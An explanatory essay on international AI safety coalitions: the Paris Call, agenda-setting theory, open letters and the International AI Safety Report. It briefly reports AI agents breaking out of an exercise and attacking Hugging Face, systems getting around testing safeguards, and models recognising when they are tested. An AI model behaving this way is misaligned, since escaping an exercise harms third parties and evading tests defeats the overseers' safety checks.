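# How NGOs, independent experts and donors build international coalitions for AI safety

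## What an AI safety coalition is and who takes part

An AI safety coalition is a group of states, companies and other bodies that publicly support a shared aim on the risks of advanced AI and work together towards it, with or without a treaty. Most of these risks come from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that develop it are called labs. Attempts to build such coalitions between governments began in November 2023, when the British government brought ministers, company heads and researchers to Bletchley Park. Civil society organisations (NGOs for short) are non-profit bodies that are independent of government and business and act for a cause or a group of people. Along with independent experts and donors, they do much of the work of getting governments and labs to make joint commitments, though they cannot pass laws as governments can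 or change models as labs can.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is an example of a coalition with a public aim and joint work to follow. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 people in Paris and online, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of the large labs, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*. They agreed on a text, published in full in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In it, the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to responsibility for each actor according to its role, and to sharing information about serious incidents.

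Even the membership is hard to establish. The Dutch copy lists nine states and nine companies. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the Canadian prime minister's office listed six states, ten companies and four civil society signatories (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri). Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The call remains open to new signatures, which explains some of the differences but not all. The Japanese firm Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, although both lists are for the same day. A membership figure for this kind of coalition is therefore of little use without a date and the name of whoever keeps the list.

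### Neighbouring things that are not coalitions

A coalition can include companies from the first day because its members don't have to ratify anything, but for the same reason no court will enforce what they agree. A treaty creates legal duties for the parties that ratify it, which are states and bodies of states such as the European Union. One example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024 and had 13 signatories by 11 February 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

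Coalitions often start at summits, which last a day or two, but a coalition exists only if the participants keep acting together afterwards. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, Australia and more than 90 other countries attended the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and about 60 of them signed its statement.

Members of an AI safety coalition worry about what AI might do no matter who holds it, so they have a reason to want their rivals to join. Members of a military or trade alliance are protecting themselves, or their commerce, against outsiders. Ten countries, including the United States and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026 out of a similar concern about who gets hold of AI. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) describes the declaration's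 subject as the protection of sensitive technologies, infrastructure and supply chains.

Standards bodies and industry associations are easier to distinguish from coalitions in theory than in practice. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, lists the standard-setters ISO and IEC alongside the Partnership on AI as private-sector initiatives. ISO and IEC publish technical specifications that anyone may adopt without committing to a political aim. An industry association represents companies in one line of business. But the Partnership on AI also has non-profit members, so the line between an industry association and a coalition is not sharp.

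### Five kinds of participant

States have legal authority. In the Paris Call, only policy makers commit to clarifying who is legally responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, and to offering whistleblowers channels that are safe from retaliation. Macron has since argued that market access should depend on accepting the call's principles, a condition only governments can enforce. Most governments lack the technology, and often lack people who understand it.

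Because labs have the models, the Paris Call reserves some promises for developers. They are to disclose capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, even one still in training or used only inside the company. Nobody outside the labs could build those mechanisms. Expertise is also concentrated in industry. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article of late 2024 on the OECD's AI policy site, industry produced 51 of the notable models of 2023 and academia 15. The share of new AI PhDs who stayed in academia fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% in 2022, while over 70% went to industry. These figures are a few years old, but they explain why a coalition without labs would have trouble learning about the technology it was coordinating on. They also explain why the article argues for including industry but warns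 against its undue influence over the findings.

NGOs can keep working on an issue for longer than a minister, who may well change jobs. They can also say publicly that an agreement is weak, which is awkward for a government that has just signed it. In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines with 20 partner organisations, according to the campaign's own material at AI Red Lines. Fourteen months later, CeSIA was criticising the Paris Call as too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

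Independent experts bring knowledge that others have grounds to believe. An expert is independent when pay, appointment and the right to publish do not depend on the parties being advised or judged. This definition excludes many people with the right knowledge. For example, the backers of the red lines campaign included an OpenAI co-founder, a Google DeepMind researcher and Anthropic's head of information security, all employees of the companies at issue. It is harder to say whether Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who spoke to the UN Security Council in September 2026, is independent. He works for no lab, but *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister boasts of investing $150 million in Bengio's efforts to build safer AI. Canada is also one of the governments that such experts advise.

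Donors are foundations, funds or wealthy people who give money for a cause without a financial return. Their money need not produce a result before the next election or quarterly report, which is almost the only advantage they have over the other participants. Canada's $150 million is therefore not donor money, because a new government could stop it. Donors are easy to overlook because no foundation appears on either list of Paris Call signatories. Some also have other roles. The Future of Life Institute, for example, makes grants and campaigns as an NGO. When national leaders called for oversight of frontier AI that September, Aguirre (2026) responded for the institute in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcoming the call and asking for practical solutions.

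### The risks, and why nobody wants to act alone

Misuse is the most familiar of the three risks that bring these coalitions together. It occurs when a person or a state uses a model to do harm that would otherwise have been too difficult. Ho and colleagues point to the design of dangerous chemicals and to code that attacks critical infrastructure. The Paris Call similarly emphasizes cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

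In a loss of control, the AI system itself causes harm by pursuing something its developers did not intend and cannot reliably stop. This was largely a theoretical worry in 2023. By September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) said the leaders who signed it had recently seen capable systems get around testing safeguards and exploit vulnerabilities.

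Racing makes both problems worse. A developer who expects a rival to release first has a reason to test less, and so does a government that fears falling behind another. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, complained that he hears the American president treat beating China as the only thing that counts, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*. Some critics of the race are also taking part in it. Macron told the UN General Assembly that a global race to develop frontier models was under way and that France meant to take part, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

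A country that regulates AI on its own faces two problems. The first is that its citizens can use models from abroad, and accidents and attacks cross borders, so Ho and colleagues doubt that national rules can manage the risks even within the country that makes them. The second is a collective-action problem, in which each party does better by leaving the work to others, even though all would gain if everyone contributed.

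Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten countries host AI developers. A country that holds its developers back loses 3 units but makes each of the ten countries, itself included, safer by 1 unit. If it acts alone, it ends up 2 units worse off. If all ten act, each loses 3 and gains 10, so each ends up 7 ahead. But a country that stays out while the other nine act gains 9 and loses nothing. Whatever the others do, a country does better by 2 if it stays out, and if all ten reason this way, they all end up with zero. The same reasoning applies to labs, which lose customers to competitors if they hold back.

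This model may not fit the worst risks. If a single reckless developer could cause the catastrophe, restraint by nine countries out of ten does little to prevent it, and the tenth country also benefits greatly from its own restraint. Each country would then hold back willingly if it trusted the others to do the same. A coalition would mostly need a credible way of checking that they do, whereas under the first model it must change countries' incentives, for instance by making market access depend on joining. Ho and colleagues expect monitoring across the great geopolitical divides to be very difficult, but they think safety could be an interest the major powers share.

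Some governments refuse to sign for reasons other than free riding. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the Paris statement of February 2025. According to Olson, in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, US Vice President JD Vance complained about excessive regulation, while a British spokesperson said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance. A text that met the UK's stated objection would presumably have put off the United States even more.

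### Five rungs of onboarding

Onboarding means bringing a state or a lab into a coalition, from a first meeting to a commitment that can be checked. It helps to picture it as a ladder, with one known example for each rung:

1. Attending. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris Call meeting and the United States did not sign, as Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) shows.
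2. Endorsing a statement. The leaders' call of September 2026 had 22 political leaders behind it at its launch, by the count in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.
3. Making a specific promise. At Bletchley and Seoul large AI firms undertook, as Olson puts it, to test their systems with a new network of government safety institutes.
4. Accepting outside checks. Six American companies have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor of model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.
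5. Accepting binding law. The Council of Europe convention is the nearest example.

Only the step from the third rung to the fourth changes what outsiders can know, because a lab that only promises will usually also report on whether it kept the promise. The White House example is weak, since it is national, its deadline had not arrived when the companies set it on 3 December, and the companies will choose and pay the auditor, which fails the test of independence given above. International efforts have at best partly reached the fourth rung. Developers in the Paris Call agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a good deal of discretion. The leaders' call raises the possibility of an international institution that could verify compliance but does not create one.

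The fifth rung is still empty for frontier AI safety at the global level. The Council of Europe convention binds a state only after it ratifies, and it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which overlap only in part with misuse and loss of control. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to begin discussing a common framework for AI risk and to establish it within the following year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

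Parties do not always climb the rungs in order. On 11 February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom were both among the 13 signatories of the Council of Europe convention, yet that same week both refused to endorse a summit statement with no legal force. A rung therefore describes one party's commitment to one text, and is weak evidence of how keen a government is in general. Parties can also move quickly, or appear to. Arab 48 reported that Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone took part in the Paris Call meeting without signing, but all three are on the Dutch list. Either they moved up a rung within about a day or the first lists were incomplete.

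### A short timeline

- 1–2 November 2023: at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, the United States and China among them, sign a declaration on AI risks.
- 21–22 May 2024: at the Seoul summit, AI companies make safety commitments.
- 5 September 2024: the Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
- 10–11 February 2025: the AI Action Summit meets in Paris; the United States and the United Kingdom do not sign its statement.
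- September 2025: NGOs and academics launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- 21 September 2026: the leaders of Finland and Norway launch A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.
- 9 November 2026: states and labs sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.
- 23 November 2026: at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres calls for talks on a global framework for AI risk.
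- 3 December 2026: the White House and six companies set dates for carrying out the voluntary accord they signed on 29 September.

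## Agenda-setting: how AI risk became a matter for governments

Agenda-setting means getting decision-makers to treat an issue, described in a particular way, as something they must deal with. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the classic account by the political scientist John Kingdon, defines the agenda as the list of subjects to which officials, and people outside government who work closely with them, are paying serious attention at a given time. NGOs and experts try to get subjects onto that list.

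When campaigners claim success, they often fail to distinguish three kinds of influence that need separate evidence. Officials may start discussing a subject, which shows in speeches, hearings and summit programmes. They may also adopt a campaign's framing, meaning its account of what the problem is and therefore which remedies make sense. When they do, they usually borrow its vocabulary. Or a government may make a decision it would not otherwise have made. This is the hardest to show, because it requires estimating what the government would have done without the campaign.

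Governments can discuss a risk for years without reaching a decision. In November 2026, a UN-backed conference in Geneva discussed autonomous weapons, which can kill without human control. It agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. The convention under which the talks are held works by consensus, so any state can block a text. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), complained that states had settled for just talking about the issue "for the 14th year".

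People can also agree that a subject matters but describe different problems. At the Bridgetown summit two days later, Guterres spoke of power moving from states to a few companies and people, as dpa-AFX reported. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought AI was in some ways advancing faster than safety, but he also wanted it to spread faster in the global South. Regulating companies is the natural remedy for corporate power, while loss of control calls for testing models and limiting what developers may build.

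### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US federal government in the late 1970s, mainly about health and transport. He concluded that three mostly independent processes, which he called streams, run side by side, and that policy seldom moves in an orderly line from problem to solution.

In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they should fix. Routine statistics, complaints about an existing programme or a focusing event such as a disaster can persuade them. AI had a focusing event in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of an exercise and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack went on for days before Hugging Face itself raised the alarm, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part.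 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later disclosed further hacking incidents.

The policy stream consists of proposals that researchers, civil servants and think tanks draft, criticise and recombine, often for years. Most are abandoned, and those that survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable and compatible with officials' values. They often exist before the event that creates demand for them. Two members of the US House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed the Frontier Act on 23 July 2026, in the same month as the attack. The bill covers transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting, and its sponsors are unlikely to have developed all of those ideas in a few days.

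The political stream consists of the public mood, organised interests and changes of personnel. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned, warning that the labs were gambling with people's lives. According to Common Dreams, his post had 153 million views in 36 hours. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slower pace of development, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. But President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and the Speaker of the House sent members home to campaign, which made legislation before January 2027 unlikely.

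A policy window is a short period in which the three streams can meet, but someone still has to join them. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They use their time, reputation or money to attach a favoured proposal to a problem while politicians are receptive. Some windows recur on a schedule, such as the UN General Assembly's high-level week. Alexander Stubb of Finland and Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched their leaders' call during that week, two months after the attack.

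Policy windows close when officials feel they have dealt with the issue, when another crisis displaces it, or when the people involved leave. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as dpa-AFX noted, and his successor may care less about the framework Guterres has asked for.

Kingdon's model has two weaknesses here. He based it on one national government, whereas international politics has no single agenda or deciding vote. Analysts also tend to identify a window only after it has opened, which makes the model easy to fit to almost any story. A forecast is better evidence. In March 2026, four months before the attack, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that rapid progress might become politically feasible only in a crisis. Governments did respond to the crisis when it came, but so far only with voluntary statements.

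### Six public statements

FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Dawn, but no leading lab paused. The signatories included Elon Musk, who later started his own lab, xAI.

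On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research NGO, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing committed them to nothing, which is presumably why company heads who had not paused development could sign. The statement drew attention to a problem without proposing a policy, so in Kingdon's terms it contributed only to the problem stream.

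The Global Call for AI Red Lines came more than two years later. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with over 200 prominent backers, according to CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. A red line is a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The signatories want governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* now has more than 300 individual signatories and 90 organisations. They include several Chinese academics and Z.ai, a Chinese lab.

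The organisers don't endorse any particular line and only give examples, such as keeping nuclear launch decisions away from AI or banning systems that copy themselves without human authorisation. Leaving the choice open helped them gather signatures, but it left governments without a text to adopt. In the first six months the organisers held six workshops in five countries and dealt with diplomats from more than twenty countries.

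Their account of what this achieved should be read with care. They report that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" at every workshop, and take this as a sign of convergence. But the campaign convened the workshops, and its own examples cover all six areas. The campaign's account of developments since the launch also lists Pope Francis among the leaders voicing support for binding guardrails, although he died five months before the launch.

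In October 2025 FLI followed with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could be safe and the public strongly supported it. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signatories including the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. The closest legislative proposal came almost a year later, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The Hugging Face attack had happened by then, so the bill can't be credited to the statement alone.

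FLI repeated the superintelligence demand, in very similar words, in the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles, although news reports gave the number as 34. They range from off-switches for powerful systems to criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Unions, churches and progressive groups supported the declaration. Emilia Javorsky explained in Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration* that the organisers deliberately left out industry figures such as Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

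Leaving out the industry made it easier to demand prison for executives, but it also meant that the declaration was no evidence of what labs would accept. To show public support, FLI relied on its own survey of 1,004 likely US voters, described in Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026). The most popular principle, with 83% agreement, was that humanity must remain in control of AI. Few people would probably choose the opposite, and agreement is little evidence of how much voters would give up to keep that control. FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre also helped to found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a standing body of more than 50 organisations whose plans include helping countries other than the United States and China coordinate.

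The last of the six came in September 2026, when civil society groups called for a global moratorium on frontier AI. The call had more than 60 backers, including both organisations and individual experts, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Lab employees had their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The government leaders who spoke up that month asked for mandatory testing but did not endorse the moratorium.

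### The end-2026 deadline

The red lines campaign has set two different goals for the end of 2026. In its call, it demands an international agreement that is already operational, with robust enforcement, by then. The FAQ on the same site describes a much easier goal, which would be met if either states started a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states launched treaty negotiations through a joint ministerial statement.

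None of the main international texts of autumn 2026 passes even the easier test. The September leaders' call does not specify the capability thresholds at which its proposed institution would convene governments, according to Hindustan Times. Guterres's request at Bridgetown resembles an invitation to negotiate, but it came from the Secretary-General, not the General Assembly. On autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, governments gave themselves until 2028.

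The Paris Call of November comes closest in substance. Its signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common public repository and to consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). One of the campaign's proposed red lines would forbid developing any system that people cannot immediately shut down. The developers who promised shutdown mechanisms in Paris have accepted part of that idea, but the Paris Call does not forbid a system whose shutdown mechanism fails.

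By early December, governments had effectively missed the deadline, although a late resolution was still formally possible. The timetable was short but not unreasonable. In October 1996, Canada invited states to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines by December 1997, and they did. The red lines campaign allowed about the same amount of time. But Canada had diplomats to run the landmine negotiations and moved the talks out of the consensus forum where they had stalled, whereas no state did the same for red lines.

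The campaign has had more success with its vocabulary. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, which brings together national parliaments, cites the call in its material on the role parliaments should play in setting limits for AI. The campaign deserves only part of the credit, because AI companies had already promised at Seoul in 2024 to define thresholds for intolerable risk.

### Letters or events?

Campaigners often credit the open letters of 2023 with bringing about the summit at Bletchley Park. Another explanation is that ministers would have acted anyway, because ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and they could see for themselves what it did. The dates alone are not enough to show which is right, because GPT-4 and the pause letter came out about a week apart.

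The most useful evidence would be internal minutes, briefing notes and drafts that show what officials were reading when they changed course. Britain normally transfers such records to its National Archives after about 20 years, so the papers on the Bletchley summit are due in the 2040s. Until then, the evidence consists of public documents, speeches and a few recollections.

The British government's approach to AI changed quickly in 2023. On 29 March it published a white paper that proposed light regulation through existing regulators, and ten weeks later it announced a global summit on AI safety. In between, on 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Downing Street's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. The extinction statement came out six days later, so it can't have introduced the subject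 to him. The pause letter might have, or the three executives, who were worried about the technology they were building and went on to sign the extinction statement.

Other evidence suggests that the letters had influence. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament published an open letter that rejected some of the pause letter's more alarming claims, accepted its core message and asked for a world summit. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address that September, and Sunak quoted it in a speech a week before the Bletchley summit. Politicians had clearly adopted the framing, but both speeches came after Britain had announced the summit, and the quotations may show only that speechwriters found the statement useful.

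In May 2023, US Senator Richard Blumenthal used the technology itself to make his case, opening a hearing with an AI clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. President Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden was already impressed and alarmed by what he had seen of AI, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain then gave him plenty more to worry about. Such anecdotes are weak evidence, but they are a reason to be cautious about crediting a single letter with putting AI risk on the government's agenda.

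The following years allow a better comparison, because campaigners published several large statements when nothing dramatic had just happened. The red lines call, the superintelligence statement and the Pro-Human declaration all had famous signatories. The red lines campaign's account of the months after its launch lists workshops, meetings and expressions of interest, but no government that adopted a red line because of the campaign. After the break-ins of summer 2026, more than twenty leaders signed a joint call within about two months.

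Officials gave reasons that fit this pattern. On 3 September 2026, American state legislators called the reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). In Bridgetown, Guterres cited recent outages, cyberattacks and the warnings of leading AI developers, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Concern about catastrophic risk also put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's September meeting with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

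The incidents probably explain why governments acted when they did, but they explain less of what governments proposed. Officials read the Hugging Face attack as an early sign of losing control, though they could have treated it as an ordinary security failure. The leaders' call cites warnings from scientists and technology executives alongside the break-ins, and years of campaigning may have prepared officials to see the attack that way. But hundreds of cooperating agents might have looked like a loss of control even to people who had never heard the warnings, and there is no comparable case that could rule this out.

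Some of the groundwork predates the summer. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems* reports that the UN launched the dialogue in September 2025 and called for candidates for a 40-member scientific panel. Both the dialogue and the panel grew out of an agreement that member states adopted in 2024. The proposal for an international inspectorate may also have come from several sources. The red lines campaign wants a verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but OpenAI's leaders had suggested something similar in May 2023. No available evidence shows that any one of the public statements changed a government's decision by itself.

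### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics accept that the letters worked and regret it. Within days of the pause letter, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected that it focused on hypothetical risks and neglected harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. A *Nature* editorial made a similar case in June 2023. Before Bletchley, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak that the summit marginalised the people AI affects most. The British NGO Connected by Data helped coordinate the letter.

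The argument is that ministers and newspapers have limited attention, and that extinction is more gripping than a biased hiring tool. Talk of extinction may also suit the labs, since it makes their products sound powerful and moves the discussion to future models. If the argument is right, more concern about catastrophe should come with less concern about discrimination, surveillance and working conditions.

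Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make the public less worried about AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025), reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, reported its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Participants in every condition worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

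This is good evidence about how people react to headlines but much weaker evidence about governments, because a survey respondent can worry about two things at once, while a ministry has to divide limited staff between them.

The actions of campaigners and leaders since 2023 mostly count against crowding out. In July 2026, before the UN dialogue met in Geneva, more than 50 organisations and experts asked governments for ten measures to make AI safe for children, according to Save the Children. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reported that France was due to present a separate charter on children and AI in November, the day after the Paris Call, with OpenAI and Anthropic among the expected participants. Macron said a single framework should address dangers to children, democratic security and national security.

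The two camps have also moved closer together. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, list mass surveillance, discrimination and the water use of data centres alongside catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Connected by Data signed the red lines call two years after helping to organise the protest about Bletchley. Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation criticised Hinton in 2023 for playing down present harms, and in 2026 she endorsed that year's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The organisations behind the declaration include the Center for Countering Digital Hate and several children's groups, and seven of its principles concern childhood, family and everyday life.

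Still, the critics have a case about particular institutions and texts. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute at the time of Bletchley. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Paris Call also leaves discrimination out of its priorities for evaluators. Extinction talk may not be the reason for either choice, since governments have long had their own reasons to put national security first.

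## Expert authority: how independent scientists give states shared facts

Once a risk is on a government's agenda, ministers have to decide how serious it is. AI labs know more than ministers do, but the labs are selling the product. Another country's officials may also know more, but a rival government has little reason to believe them. Since 2023, states and scientists have therefore tried to produce assessments that many governments can accept as a starting point, even if they disagree about what to do.

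The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on knowledge and power, set out the standard concept for experts who do this. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members can come from different disciplines, but they share four things. The scientists who warned about the ozone layer in the 1970s and 1980s illustrate each of them:

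- Values that give them a reason to act. The ozone scientists wanted to protect people from ultraviolet radiation.
- Beliefs about cause and effect. They thought that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in fridges and spray cans, destroyed ozone high in the atmosphere.
- Standards for judging evidence, in this case atmospheric measurements and chemical models.
- A common policy aim, which was to limit the chemicals.

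Members of an epistemic community want a policy because of their shared causal beliefs, and would lose their reason for wanting it if those beliefs turned out to be false. A lobby also has a policy aim, but its members are united by an interest, so they can keep lobbying when the research goes against them. Members of a profession such as economics share training and standards of evidence without agreeing on a policy. Officials appoint the members of a government advisory body and give them a question, and those members may agree on very little. An epistemic community sometimes gains influence by dominating such a body.

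### Why governments turn to experts, and when they stop

Haas thought two kinds of uncertainty create demand for experts. A state's success may depend on what other states choose, and its own actions may have consequences it can only partly estimate. In both cases, governments want an account of how a physical or social process works and what is likely to follow if they intervene. Raw data and guesses about other states' intentions don't help much. For example, a health minister can't learn from a list of benchmark scores whether a model makes a pandemic more likely.

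Theory matters most when nobody has experienced the danger they fear. Adler (1992) argued in *The emergence of cooperation* that American specialists were key to creating the shared international understanding behind nuclear arms control. There had been no nuclear war to learn from, so leaders' expectations depended partly on the specialists' models. Governments thinking about a catastrophic loss of control over AI are in a similar position.

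Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research on epistemic communities had looked narrowly at groups of scientists. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) took five conditions for expert influence from Cross's work and applied them to AI researchers. Experts have more influence when the issue is uncertain and prominent, when they have access to decision-makers, when the policy field is coherent, when they get involved early, while the questions are still technical, and when they are more credible and united than their competitors. The paper judged that AI researchers largely met these conditions and would probably continue to. By late 2026 presidents were arguing about AI in public, so the early technical phase was clearly over.

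Haas didn't expect experts to override power. One study in his collection, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that expert agreement was possible only on matters kept away from political conflict. Experts can also agree and be wrong. Haas cited work on the "cult of the offensive" before 1914, when European military planners shared a faith in attack that helped cause the First World War.

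The first International AI Safety Report, described below, came out in January 2025 to inform the Paris summit. Thirteen days later, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain had commissioned the Report, so it probably didn't refuse because it doubted the science. Expert advice tends to have less influence when the argument moves from what is true to who should bear the costs, because experts have no special authority on the second question.

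### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for a shared review of the science. According to the UK government (2025), Britain, as the host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to deliver it and agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term home for it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

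More than 100 experts contributed to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of the report. A team of over 30 people wrote it, and an Expert Advisory Panel commented on it. The panel had one nominee each from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD. China was among those countries. The United States withheld its support and nominated no one, although researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT were among the writers.

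Not all the nominees are independent experts. In the interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), they included a European Commission official, a French official and the British government's chief scientific adviser. They have less power than the title of their panel suggests, because of how the editing works:

1. Outside specialists review early drafts.
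2. The writers produce a consolidated draft, which goes to the country nominees, a group of senior scientists, companies and civil society organisations.
3. The writers consider the comments and adopt those they find appropriate. The country nominees give technical feedback only, and the writers, led by the chair, have full discretion over the text.

When the UK government announced the Report's principles in 2024, it named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. This takes time and lets them weaken sentences they dislike, but it also makes the result harder for them to disown. The AI Report, by contrast, included evidence published up to December 2025 and came out two months later, and no government had to accept any of it. Governments can still limit how open the process is, because the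 UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) says its openness should be subject to government confidentiality and security classification.

The 2026 writers agreed that AI capabilities were still improving, though unevenly. They also agreed that testing models before release had become harder, because models more often recognised that they were being tested. They found that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. They concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

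The contributors could not settle whether AI progress until 2030 would stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, and considered all three plausible. They also left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, and how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still prevents people from making biological weapons. Economists disagreed about AI's effect on jobs. The introduction says that contributors differ on some points but all believe in constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI, a shared belief that gives governments little to act on.

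The Report also makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless rules and those that wait may leave people exposed to harm, but it doesn't say which mistake is worse. This restraint makes it easier for countries with opposed policies to nominate people, and it lets both sides of a policy dispute quote the same edition.

### Dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists

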